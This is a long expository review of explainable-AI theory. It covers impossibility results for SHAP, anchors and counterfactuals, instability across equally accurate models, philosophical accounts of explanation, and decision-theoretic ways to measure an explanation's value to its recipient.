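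An abductive explanation gives the same kind of guarantee, without exceptions. Günther and colleagues' argument also applies to it if the inputs it covers have a positive probability. In the two-feature example, "x1 = 1" meets this condition because it covers half of all inputs. But an abductive explanation that fixes a continuous feature at exactly 1.4 covers inputs with a total probability of zero. For trees of any depth, it is uninformative by this definition, even though it is true and a computer can prove it. Replacing the exact value with a range, as Rocha Filho and colleagues do, solves the problem. So does rounding, if many inputs then share the same value.

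Anchor software estimates precision from samples, so it can't normally certify that the precision is exactly 1. Bassan and colleagues found that most anchors for images were not sufficient, which suggests that this limitation matters in practice.

Similarly, the closest counterfactual is informative because every input nearer to the instance must have the original class. If we know only that the model would approve the applicant at an income of £45,000, a complex enough model could still reject her at £45,001. Practical tools usually search for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the closest, so they don't guarantee that every nearer input has the original class.

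### Certainty and probability

Collecting more explanations does not help. Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results still hold for any finite number of gradients, SHAP explanations, counterfactuals or non-overlapping anchors with precision below 1. This seems to undermine the common practice of averaging SHAP scores over many instances to understand a whole model.

But by Günther and colleagues' definition, an explanation reveals only what it lets the recipient rule out with certainty. By that standard, a thousand correct test predictions would also reveal nothing about the next one, since a deep enough tree can match all thousand and predict anything on other inputs. Testing works because it supports conclusions that are probably true. Explanations might do the same if training tends to produce well-behaved models, but Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version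 of their theory to future work. Their theorems, which cover only tabular data, refute the claim that a SHAP score proves how a complex model behaves on other inputs, but are weaker evidence against using many scores as a rough guide.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

An explanation can also change when the model is retrained, even if the model's accuracy doesn't. Suppose two features, x1 and x2, are always equal in the data. A model that outputs x1 and a model that outputs x2 make the same prediction for every input that occurs, but marginal SHAP gives all the credit to x1 in the first model and to x2 in the second. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that are about equally good.

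Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, derive an impossibility theorem from this effect. It concerns rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as their average absolute SHAP score. They consider three desirable properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
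- It is *stable* if it is the same for all the models.
- It is *complete* if it ranks every pair of features, without ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.

No ranking of features can be complete, stable and faithful if two of the models rely on a pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose one model relies more on income than on debt, and another relies more on debt. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say income. Stability requires the same ranking for the second model, but faithfulness to that model requires debt to come first.

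The authors acknowledge in an appendix that this is close to restating the assumption that models disagree. Their argument about when disagreement must occur is more substantial. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping them inside a model produces another model with the same accuracy and the opposite ranking of the two.

Caraker and colleagues also measured how common disagreement is. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if more than 10% of the models departed from the majority's order for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest. Datasets with many features qualify more easily because one unstable pair is enough.

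In a simulation with 6,602 rejected loan applicants and five correlated income features, 43% of the applicants got a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models produced the explanation. But correlation alone doesn't cause this instability. In data from the lender Lending Club, two features had a correlation of 0.86, yet their ranking was the same in every model because one was clearly more important.

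The paper formalizes its theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the formalization, which contains 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms. The central theorem needs none of the axioms, only the assumption that models disagree. The formalization also exposed two contradictions in the original axioms. One axiom had implied that each correlated feature dominates equally often in every collection of models, which is false when the models are identical.

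Lean guarantees that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real training. For instance, some of the numerical results assume that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it, which was only roughly true in the experiments. Lean also doesn't check the prose, which wrongly describes Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when in fact SHAP satisfies both.

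The proposed remedy is to average the importance scores of about 25 models and report a tie where the models don't agree on an order. This gives a more stable ranking of which features matter in the data, but it doesn't describe the model a bank has deployed. That model's scores can be computed exactly and don't change unless the bank retrains it.

Caraker and colleagues also argue that explanations of single predictions are, on average, at least as unstable as overall rankings of features. Their argument assumes that averaging over instances leaves the gap between two features' scores unchanged, which needn't be true. If income decides the prediction for half of all applicants and debt decides it for the other half, the two features could be nearly tied in overall importance while their ranking for each applicant is stable.

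### What a recipient can still learn

These theorems don't rule out using explanations for debugging or exploration. A developer who sees a suspicious score can change the feature and run the model again, so a misleading score wastes only a little time. Günther and colleagues explicitly exempt such uses and limit their warning to settings where recipients need conclusions they can rely on.

Explanations of simple models can support reliable conclusions. If a model is known to be linear, one prediction and its gradient determine the whole function. A simple model can still be hard to read. For example, a decision tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, far more than most people would want to inspect.

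For a complex model, the provider can add a fact about the model's smoothness or depth to the explanation. Suppose the gradient shows that the applicant's score rises by 0.02 per extra £1,000 of income. This alone implies nothing about the effect of an extra £10,000. If the provider also guarantees that the rate never changes by more than 0.001 for each extra £1,000, then an extra £10,000 must raise the score by between 0.15 and 0.25.

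A provider can supplement a counterfactual in the same way. Suppose the applicant's score at an income of £45,000 would be 0.1 above the approval threshold, and the score never changes by more than 0.02 per £1,000 of income. Then, if nothing else in her file changes, the model will approve her at any income between £40,000 and £50,000. A looser limit would guarantee approval over a narrower range. If the provider could promise only a limit of 0.5 per £1,000, the guarantee would extend just £200 on either side of £45,000.

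## What makes an explanation good for the person who receives it?

An explanation can be guaranteed to be true and still be useless to the person who receives it. If a bank promises a retired loan applicant that its model would approve her at any income above £45,000, she learns something true that she can't act on. One could call this a bad explanation or a good one given to the wrong person. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether a theory of explanation has to mention the recipient.

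### Explanation as deduction

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, define explanation without reference to the person who receives it. An explanation is an argument whose premises state general laws and, usually, particular conditions, and whose conclusion describes the event being explained. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, at least one of the laws must be needed to derive it, and the premises must be testable and true.

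"Studies in the Logic of Explanation" gives the example of a thermometer in hot water, where the mercury first drops and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms too, and expands more than the glass. Anyone who knew the laws of thermal expansion and the facts about the thermometer could have predicted this. The paper argues that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether someone gives the argument before or after the event.

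An abductive explanation fits this pattern. The model plays the part of the law, the fixed features are the conditions, and the prediction follows.

In 1971 Wesley Salmon published an example of a valid argument with true premises that fails to explain its conclusion. John Jones regularly takes birth control pills, and no man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, so Jones does not get pregnant. The argument would not be valid without the law in its second premise, but the pills make no difference to whether Jones gets pregnant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* quotes Salmon as saying that irrelevancies are harmless in arguments but "fatal in explanations".

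### The pills and minimality

Hempel and Oppenheim require an explanation's laws to be necessary for deriving its conclusion, but they don't require this of every condition it mentions. Abductive explanations meet a stricter standard, because every feature in them must be needed to guarantee the model's prediction. This gives some protection against the problem in Salmon's example.

Suppose a model uses two features, sex and pill use, to predict whether a person could become pregnant, and outputs "yes" only for women who don't take the pill. Jones is a man who takes the pill. His sex and pill use together guarantee the output "no", but his sex alone is enough to guarantee it, so the minimal set leaves out pill use.

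But pill use alone guarantees "no", because the model also outputs "no" for every woman on the pill. "Takes the pill" is therefore a second abductive explanation of Jones's prediction. Minimality removes redundant features from a set, but it doesn't remove a whole set that another set makes redundant. Pill use is an abductive explanation regardless of how the model computes its output, even if the model is a decision tree that tests sex first and so never tests Jones's pill use.

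This explanation is correct as a claim about the model's outputs. If somebody changed the recorded sex to female, the output would still be "no". But a recipient would be wrong to take it as the reason Jones isn't pregnant.

### Surprise, context and what would have happened otherwise

Gärdenfors (1980), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, argued that one can judge an explanation only relative to what somebody knows, and that its main purpose is to make the fact less surprising to that person. It should raise the probability that the person would have assigned to the fact before learning of it. If Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, "I was just in Rome" is a good answer, unless Bob knows that it rained in Rome all week.

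But an explanation that cites Jones's pills can pass this test too. Someone who knows that the pills prevent pregnancy, but not whether men can get pregnant, will be less surprised that Jones isn't pregnant after hearing that he takes them.

Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1980 that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that context determines what the question means. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam and not somebody else, or why the apple and not something else. Context also determines what kind of answer is relevant, such as a cause or a function. Peter Achinstein also thought explanation depends on context, and treated it as something a speaker does to make a matter understandable to an audience.

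Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen puts no limits on what counts as relevant. Someone could explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets, just by choosing "astral influence" as the relevance relation. A defender can reply that current science rules this relation out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this reply is plausible but deflating, because it makes a scientific explanation whatever answer current science accepts.

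James Woodward's account deals with the pills more directly. For Woodward, an explanation of an outcome lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The differences have to come from an intervention, which changes one thing and leaves the rest of the system alone. If Jones stopped taking the pills, he still wouldn't get pregnant, so the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant. But we can ask endless questions of this kind about any outcome, and Woodward's account leaves open which ones an explanation should answer.

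### What people expect from an explanation

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, looked for guidance in the social sciences. He complained that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, although the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. His review drew on more than 250 publications and reached four main conclusions:

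- **Explanations are contrastive.** People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't mention the alternative.
- **They are selective.** People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of very many, and cognitive biases influence the choice.
- **Causes satisfy people better than probabilities.** A statistical generalization is unsatisfying unless a causal explanation of the generalization comes with it.
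- **Explanations are social.** They are part of a conversation, and depend on what the explainer thinks the other person believes.

Miller illustrates these ideas with an imaginary program that identifies arthropods from a few features. In his table, a beetle and a fly differ only in the number of eyes, while a beetle and a bee also differ in their wings and in whether they have a stinger. The right answer to "Why is this a beetle?" therefore depends on what else the person thought it might be. Contrastive explanations in the logical account are less specific, because they list changes that would lead to a different prediction, no matter which one.

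The review is a good guide to how people explain everyday events to each other. In one experiment it describes, participants watched two balls collide and judged what would have happened without the collision. Eye tracking showed that they traced the path the ball would have taken. Miller plausibly argues that such findings apply to AI, but the review doesn't test this. Evidence of which explanations people accept also doesn't show which ones are good for them, especially if biases affect their choices.

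### A model of a helpful answer

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) combines Woodward's idea with a theory of conversation. In its five-part model, a speaker answers a listener's why-question, and the answer is better the more it helps the listener.

**The listener's beliefs.** The listener knows that the fact being explained is true, but not why. He considers several causal situations possible, each consisting of a causal model (which variables depend on which, and how) and the values of its background variables. He assigns each situation *s* a prior probability. For example, suppose Bob knows that Alice is tanned, and that she tans if she is in Rome and it is sunny there, or if she visits a tanning salon. Five of the eight possible combinations of these three conditions would account for her tan.

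**The meaning of "because".** The statement "the fact is true because X" is true in exactly those situations where X is an actual cause of the fact, meaning an event that really contributed to it. A listener who takes a message *m* literally rules out the situations where it is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest:

literal(s | m) ∝ prior(s) if m is true in s, and 0 otherwise

When Alice answers "because I was in Rome", two of Bob's five situations remain. It was sunny in Rome in both, so he also learns that it was sunny, although she didn't mention the weather.

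**The speaker's choice.** The listener has to choose an action *a*, which brings a reward R(a, s). He tends to choose whichever action has the highest expected reward given his beliefs, and a number β sets how reliably he does so. The usefulness U(m, s) of a message is the average reward he gets after hearing it, if *s* is the true situation. The speaker, who knows the true situation, weighs this against the effort of producing and understanding the message:

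speaker(m | s) ∝ exp(β · [U(m, s) − cost(m)])

The speaker has a β of her own, and the higher it is, the more reliably she picks the best message.

**The listener's reasoning about that choice.** A more sophisticated listener asks why she chose this message and not another:

pragmatic(s | m) ∝ prior(s) · speaker(m | s)

The goodness of an explanation is the sophisticated listener's expected reward after hearing it, minus his expected reward from acting on his prior alone, with both calculated for the true situation. If the result is negative, giving no explanation would have been better.

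The pills can be a problem here too, because Harding and colleagues count both factors as causes when either would have been enough. In a crude causal model, where being male or taking the pill is enough to prevent pregnancy, the pills are therefore a cause of Jones's failure to get pregnant. A finer model can add a variable for whether the pills stopped an ovulation. They didn't in Jones's case, so Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause excludes them in the finer model.

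### Should Bob replace his roof?

A thatched house near Bob's burns down during a drought. He knows about the thatch and the drought, but not whether either can cause a fire. His own roof is also thatched, and he wants to replace it only if thatch contributes to fires. Harding and colleagues give him these rewards:

| What caused the fire | Replace the roof | Keep the roof |
|---|---|---|
| thatch alone | 0 | −1 |
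| drought alone | 0 | 1 |
| thatch and drought, both needed | 0 | −1 |
| thatch or drought, either enough | 0 | −1 |

Suppose that both were in fact needed. Alice can then truthfully answer "because the roof was thatched" or "because there was a drought". If Bob considers the four possibilities equally likely, each answer rules out exactly one of them, so the two are equally informative. They are not equally useful. With β = 1, a Bob who takes them literally behaves as follows:

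| What Bob hears | Expected reward of keeping the roof, by his beliefs | Chance that he replaces it | His actual expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −1/2 | 62% | −0.38 |
| "because the roof was thatched" | −1 | 73% | −0.27 |
| "because there was a drought" | −1/3 | 58% | −0.42 |

The answer about the drought is true and informative, and leaves him worse off than silence.

The damage is greater if Bob reasons about Alice's choice and assumes that she always picks the more useful answer. She would then mention the drought only if the thatch had played no part. So when Bob hears about the drought, he concludes that his roof is safe and keeps it with a probability of 73%. The thatch answer has a goodness of +0.11, and the drought answer has a goodness of −0.35.

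These gains and losses depend on Bob not always choosing the best option. In most of their examples, Harding and colleagues assume that people do. If Bob always chose the best option and started with equal prior probabilities, he would replace his roof whatever Alice said, so neither answer would be worth anything. The right answer would help him if he had started with the wrong idea. If he had been 70% sure that the drought alone was to blame, and had thought the other three possibilities equally likely, he would have kept the roof. Hearing about the thatch would then change his decision and be worth a full point.

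### Why good explanations tend to be new and short

Halpern and Pearl also defined explanation, requiring it to be minimal and to cite something the recipient doesn't already know. In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard point out that Bob already knows the roof was thatched, yet citing the thatched roof seems to be the best answer to his question. They acknowledge that the definition could be defended by saying that the real explanation is the causal information Bob picks up from the answer. They instead drop both requirements and show that they usually follow from usefulness.

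First, a good explanation tells the person something new. Suppose Bob might also have to decide whether to move to an area without droughts, which he wants to do only if droughts contribute to fires. If Alice thinks he is equally likely to face either decision, mentioning the drought is as good as mentioning the thatch. But if he already knows that the drought was a cause, mentioning it again won't help him decide whether to move, while mentioning the thatch will still help him decide about the roof. Alice should therefore tell him what he doesn't know. This follows from what helps him decide, so she doesn't need a separate rule that favors new information.

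Under the model, the best explanation is sometimes a cause the listener already knows. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is upset. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason, but wonders whether Charlie is also upset about a forgotten birthday. He wants to apologize for the birthday only if it matters. Alice has time to name only one cause, and says, "Because you were late." Taken literally, this tells Bob nothing new. But he can infer that the birthday didn't matter, because Alice would have mentioned it instead if it had, so he can leave it out of his apology.

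Brief explanations are preferred because messages take effort. In the roof example, "because of the thatch and the drought" gives Bob a more complete picture than "because of the thatch" but leads to the same decision, so the shorter answer is better if the longer one takes any more effort. But if both of Bob's roommates have been drinking his milk and he wants to confront everyone responsible, he is better off hearing both names. With the rewards Harding and colleagues choose, the second name is worth half a point to Bob if he takes answers literally, so Alice should include it unless the extra effort outweighs that half point.

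If either roommate alone could have emptied the carton, an abductive explanation couldn't name both, because each is a minimal sufficient set and the pair is not minimal. Harding and colleagues would consider this a case where minimality makes the explanation worse.

### Two people who ask about the same loan

Harding and colleagues' examples are about people explaining everyday events. The following example applies their theory to a loan model.

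The model has rejected an applicant with a low income and a missed payment on file. The people asking about the decision know what is on file, but not which of four rules the model uses:

| The model rejects people who have | Would a higher income alone reverse the decision? | Would deleting the missed payment alone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| a low income | yes | no |
| a missed payment | no | yes |
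| both | yes | yes |
| either | no | no |

The third rule is the true one. The applicant is deciding whether to work longer hours to raise her income. An adviser at a charity has evidence that the missed payment belongs to another customer, and is deciding whether to spend a day proving it. For each of them, acting is worth 1 if it reverses the decision and −1 if it doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. Both consider the four rules equally likely, and toss a coin if they can't tell which option is better.

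| What the bank tells them | Gain for the applicant | Gain for the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| "because of the low income" | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| "because of the missed payment" | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| "because of both, and either change would have been enough" | +1/2 | +1/2 |

All three statements are true. Without any explanation, the applicant has an even chance of working the extra hours, so her expected reward is 1/2. Hearing about her income makes the extra hours look worthwhile, which raises her expected reward to 1. Hearing about the missed payment makes them look like a waste of time, which lowers it to 0. The two explanations have the opposite effects on the adviser's expected reward.

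In the logical account, income and the missed payment are two equally valid contrastive explanations of this rejection. SHAP doesn't rank one above the other either. If approval counts as 1, rejection as 0 and all four combinations of feature values are equally likely, each feature scores −3/8. Each would score −1/8 if the model instead rejected anyone with either problem. The features are tied in both cases, but a higher income would get the applicant the loan only under the original model.

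### Is communication only a side issue?

Michael Strevens argues that philosophers should focus on the explanatory facts themselves rather than on how scientists communicate them. He compares studying scientists' communication to studying atmospheric distortion in astronomy, which is worth doing only to see the stars better.

Harding and colleagues reply that many supposed virtues of explanations follow from their account of communication, together with the assumption that "because" is about causes. This reply shows that communication explains a lot, but Strevens could accept it and keep his main point, because Harding and colleagues also hold that the world determines what is a cause. In their account, the listener matters only for choosing among the causes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even Hempel and Salmon agreed that different audiences need different explanations.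 A stronger challenge to Hempel and Salmon's view would be an argument that what explains a fully specified fact depends on people's interests.

Strevens's objection is less convincing for explanations of machine learning models. Even in the two-feature example, where every fact is known, people can disagree about what to tell a recipient. The facts about a large neural network are hard to obtain, and finding them is still a separate task from choosing which ones to pass on.

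### Does anything go if goodness depends on the recipient?

In an example from Norwood Russell Hanson, a physician says that a road accident victim died of multiple hemorrhage. A barrister blames the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a defective brake, and a city planner the tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen concluded that what counts as relevant changes with the context. Harding and colleagues explain the differences more simply, as four people describing parts of the same causal story to audiences with different decisions to make. If the physician had seen the crash and had to testify about the driver, she too should talk about the driver, not internal injuries.

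This is a good answer to the worry that anything could count as an explanation. Astral influence fails as an explanation because the planets didn't cause the death, even if someone would like to hear about them. Once the listener's beliefs and rewards are fixed, the goodness of each answer is fixed too.

In practice, explainers rarely know those beliefs. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability as a process that leads a particular group of people to understanding, and emphasize the importance of their background knowledge. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, adds that recipients interpret an account through their own mental models and may not take it as the analyst meant it. Harding and colleagues assume that people interpret every message correctly, though perhaps with effort, so their formula can overrate an explanation that confuses its audience.

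### When the explainer doesn't know the purpose

If the speaker can list the decisions a listener might face, she can weight each one by its probability. Suppose the bank thinks its letter is equally likely to reach the applicant or the adviser. Each short statement then has an average gain of 0, and the long one 1/2. The long one is better unless its extra length reduces its value by more than 1/2.

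Often there is no such list, so Harding and colleagues propose a stand-in called the manipulation game. The listener picks one factor to change, and his score is the probability that changing it would change the outcome under randomly drawn background conditions. Suppose one house in ten is thatched and there is a drought 60% of the time. If a fire requires both, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought, so it scores 0.6. Changing the drought makes a difference only when the house is thatched, so it scores 0.1. The speaker should therefore mention the thatch. If either is enough for a fire, the scores are 0.4 for the roof and 0.9 for the drought, so she should mention the drought.

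This matches a pattern from psychology experiments. People tend to cite the unusual cause when an outcome needs several causes together, and the usual cause when any one would have been enough. The model wasn't based on this pattern, so the match is evidence for the model.

The game rewards control over the outcome, so it suits someone who wants to change a decision. It poorly reflects the needs of a loan officer deciding whether to rely on the model, or an applicant looking for a mistake in her file.

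### When the explainer isn't a helpful expert

Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker knows the true situation and wants only to help, and suggest that future work could drop both assumptions. Most explanation software isn't like this speaker, because it produces the same kind of output for everyone. Listeners who treat the software like a helpful person can draw the wrong conclusions.

Suppose the bank's letters give one true reason, chosen at random when there are two. The applicant receives a letter that mentions only the missed payment. If she believes the bank chose the most useful reason for her, she will conclude that a higher income could not help, but if she knows how the letters work, she will give a higher income a 25% chance of helping. A bank could avoid some mistakes of this kind by telling people how it selects the reasons in its letters.

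Developers can also train an explainer to suit its listener. *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) compares explainers trained only for fidelity to an image classifier with explainers also trained to be useful to a listener. The listeners were models, and they were more accurate with the second kind of explainer. On a dataset of bird photographs, their accuracy for each species also correlated more strongly with the classifier's (a rank correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.25). A rival method did better still when explanations contained more than six claims. The result supports designing explanations for their use, though explanations would be expected to help the listener they were trained to help. It remains open whether people would benefit.

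A good explanation must be true as well as useful. In Harding and colleagues' formulas, the speaker avoids false statements only because they tend to lead to worse decisions. A bank employee who gave an applicant a false reason that led to the right choice could therefore score highly for goodness. A separate requirement of truth would prevent this, but a bank with its own interests could still choose the true reason least likely to prompt a complaint.

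## How can the value of an explanation to its recipient be measured?

The roof and loan examples stipulated everyone's beliefs and rewards. To find out whether a real explanation tool helps doctors, a researcher has to estimate its value from data. Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman set out a way to do this in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, the paper that treats debugging and auditing as decision problems.

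### A doctor deciding on a biopsy

A decision task consists of possible actions, possible states of the world with prior probabilities, and a utility function u(a, s) that scores each action in each state. In the paper's example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping it scores ε in both cases, where ε is between 0 and 1. The doctor should therefore order a biopsy when the probability of disease is above ε.

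The paper's yardstick for a signal V, such as a scan, is the best average score that anyone could achieve with it:

R(V) = average over v of [ max over a of E[ u(a, s) | V = v ] ]

This is the score of an ideal reasoner, who knows how often each signal occurs with each state and always picks the best action. R(∅) is the ideal reasoner's score without a signal.

Suppose ε is 1/2 and 40% of patients have the disease. Without a scan, the best policy is never to order a biopsy, so R(∅) = 0.5. Now suppose half of all scans show a shadow. Of the patients with a shadow, 70% have the disease, compared with 10% of the rest. The ideal reasoner orders biopsies only for patients with a shadow and scores ½ · 0.7 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.6.

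Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three values, where X stands for all the features of a case:

- **Theoretical value** is R(X) − R(∅), the most that anyone could gain by using the features perfectly. In the scan example it is 0.1.
- **Human-complementary value** is R(X) − R(Aᴴ), where Aᴴ is the decision a person makes without the explanation. It measures how much useful information the features contain beyond what the person's decisions already reflect.
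- **Behavioral value** is B − B₀, the average score people achieve with the explanation minus their average score without it. Measuring it takes an experiment, preferably a randomized one.

If the doctor misreads one scan in six, 60% of the patients sent for a biopsy have the disease. The doctor then scores 0.55, and the human-complementary value is 0.05. If a heatmap on the scan halves the misreadings, the score rises to 0.575. The behavioral value is then 0.025, half of the 0.05 the doctor could still have gained.

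The human-complementary value can be misleading when people misuse what they know. A doctor who ordered biopsies only for patients without a shadow would score 0.3. An ideal reasoner could score 0.6 by reversing each decision, so the human-complementary value would be 0, even though a good explanation could double the doctor's score. The behavioral value would then also exceed the theoretical value. The paper treats such a result as a sign of a badly designed study, since people who do worse than R(∅) would improve just by learning the prior probabilities.

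### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

The paper's Proposition 1 concerns an ideal reasoner who already has the features X and the model's prediction Ŷ. Adding an explanation Z doesn't raise the score:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The proof assumes that the explanation is a function of the features and the prediction. An ideal reasoner who has both can therefore work out the explanation and follow any strategy that uses it. Receiving the explanation can't hurt, because the reasoner can ignore it. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing if X contains all the model's inputs.

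The formula for theoretical value therefore doesn't include the explanation, so the value is the same for LIME, SHAP or an empty explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman call this "a feature, not a bug", because it makes researchers first check whether the task leaves any room for improvement.

Explanations can still help people, because people don't reason ideally. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computation could read the sender's plans in it, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from the message until somebody decrypts it. The paper therefore measures information relative to the prediction methods a recipient can use. By this measure, computation such as decryption can create information.

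Unlike the doctor who misreads scans, another kind of limited reasoner has the right beliefs but chooses carelessly, and might use an explanation to check whether to follow the model. Guo, Ustun and Hullman point out that both kinds of reasoner need some prior knowledge. A person with no idea how features, predictions and disease are related couldn't judge the explanation, and would have to be told directly how likely the prediction is to be correct.

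Even a perfect reasoner can need help if they don't know the relevant probabilities. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves this with an example in which the reasoner sees a count but doesn't know its average, and only the distance between the two matters. Subtracting the average from the count helps because whoever does the subtraction supplies the average. A SHAP explanation could help a doctor in a similar way, by comparing a patient's predicted risk with an average the doctor didn't know.

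### When the unknown is the model itself

In the biopsy task, the unknown is the patient's condition. For an auditor, the unknown is something about the model, so Proposition 1 can fail even for an ideal reasoner.

Suppose a model always outputs the binary feature x1 or always outputs the binary feature x2, with equal probability, and an auditor scores 1 for correctly identifying which. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, both models output 1, so an auditor who sees only the features and the prediction has an even chance of being right. If all four combinations of x1 and x2 are equally likely, the SHAP scores for x1 and x2 are 1/2 and 0 for the model that outputs x1, and 0 and 1/2 for the model that outputs x2. Seeing the SHAP scores therefore raises the auditor's expected score from 1/2 to 1.

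The proof fails for an audit because the auditor can't work out the SHAP scores from the features and the prediction without running the model again. The paper's notation leaves the model out of the explanation function. This doesn't matter in the biopsy task, because an ideal reasoner who knows how the features relate to the disease doesn't need facts about the model. It matters in an audit because the auditor is trying to learn those facts.

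### The demonstration on chest radiographs

Guo, Ustun and Hullman estimated these quantities from a public collection of hospital records and chest X-rays, with ε = 0.5. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline R(∅).

They then compared four explanations by R(Z) − R(∅), the gain for an ideal reasoner who sees only the explanation. Two of them showed the doctor a similar case, one with the same predicted label and one with a different label. These scored higher than the other two, LIME and SHAP, but all four fell well short of 0.12, so a doctor would still have to get most of the useful information from the radiograph. They warn that this ranking may not match the explanations' usefulness in practice. A heatmap that reveals little by itself could still direct a doctor to the right part of the image.

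The demonstration provides little evidence about what doctors know. The "disease" is a blood-test result above a threshold, and the "human" decisions came from applying a rule to radiologists' reports. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which means that these decisions contained almost no information about the blood tests.

The figure of 0.12 also depends on how the data were grouped. No two radiographs are alike, so without grouping, the ideal reasoner could memorize every outcome and score perfectly. To prevent this, similar cases were treated as identical. Since grouping discards detail, a doctor looking at the original images could in principle score above the supposed upper bound.

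### Results on human decisions and on an audit

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also reanalyzed two earlier experiments in which people classified reviews with an AI's help. The table gives the behavioral value as a change in accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals for the hotel reviews.

| Task | Explanation | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | heatmap of influential words | +10 (7 to 13) |
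| Spotting fake hotel reviews | similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | heatmap of random words | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Judging whether book or beer reviews are positive | four kinds of highlighted text | between −2 and +1 |

Without explanations, people's judgments of the hotel reviews captured only about 20% of the theoretical value, so people had a lot to gain. For the book and beer reviews, the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own judgments lacked. The paper concludes that its framework would have predicted the second failure, which is plausible, although the result was already known.

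The random heatmaps carry no information about whether a review is fake, yet they helped people almost as much as the real ones. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully or rely more on the AI. Researchers therefore need to compare an explanation's effect on behavior with that of a dummy explanation before crediting the effect to the explanation's content.

The paper's other application is to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. One language model was trained on toxic comments and another on harmless ones, and the task was to tell which had produced a text. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can describe. The explanations' theoretical usefulness stopped growing after three features, which contained nearly all the available information. The decision-maker's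 accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five.

That decision-maker was another language model, Qwen3-14B, so the result isn't about people. The benchmark is also questionable. Prompts were assigned to the two models at random, so a prompt alone reveals nothing about which model received it, and R(X) − R(∅) should be zero if X is the prompt. The paper reports a positive value, which must come from the models' outputs and the explanations, because its grouping procedure uses both to sort the prompts. Proposition 1 doesn't apply in this case.

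The framework can also guide the design of explanations. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, replaced SHAP's value function with the payoff that a prediction adds to people's own decisions. They used the resulting scores to highlight features in an ordinary SHAP list. In their experiment, 421 people guessed house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. When the AI used two features whose meaning the researchers had hidden from participants, its help reduced the average error by 6.9 percentage points with the highlighting, 5.9 with SHAP alone and 6.0 with no explanation. For an AI without those features, the reduction with highlighting was 5.3 points, below that AI's average of 6.0 across all conditions, so highlighting seems to help only when the AI uses information that people lack.

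### Predicting the model's outputs

A more common measure is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do, a property called simulatability. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed having people predict a model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to change. Prediction is a decision task in which the state is the model's output for another input and the utility is 1 for a correct guess. Explanations can help even an ideal reasoner with this task, because the model is unknown.

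The two-feature example shows how much an explanation's score depends on what the recipient already knows. Suppose a recipient who knows the output at (1, 1) gets a point for each of the other three outputs that they can work out exactly. The abductive explanation, "x1 = 1 guarantees the output 1", gives them one point, for (1, 0). The SHAP scores alone give them none, because they only relate the three unknown outputs to each other. But once the recipient knows from the abductive explanation that the output at (1, 0) is 1, the SHAP scores imply that the other two are 3/2 and −1/2, which adds two points.

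In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed a careful version of the test for people. Participants predicted a model's outputs, studied explanations, and predicted again. They never saw explanations of the test inputs, because a LIME explanation nearly reveals the output. Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases in which the model was right and wrong, so that participants couldn't predict its outputs just by knowing the true answers.

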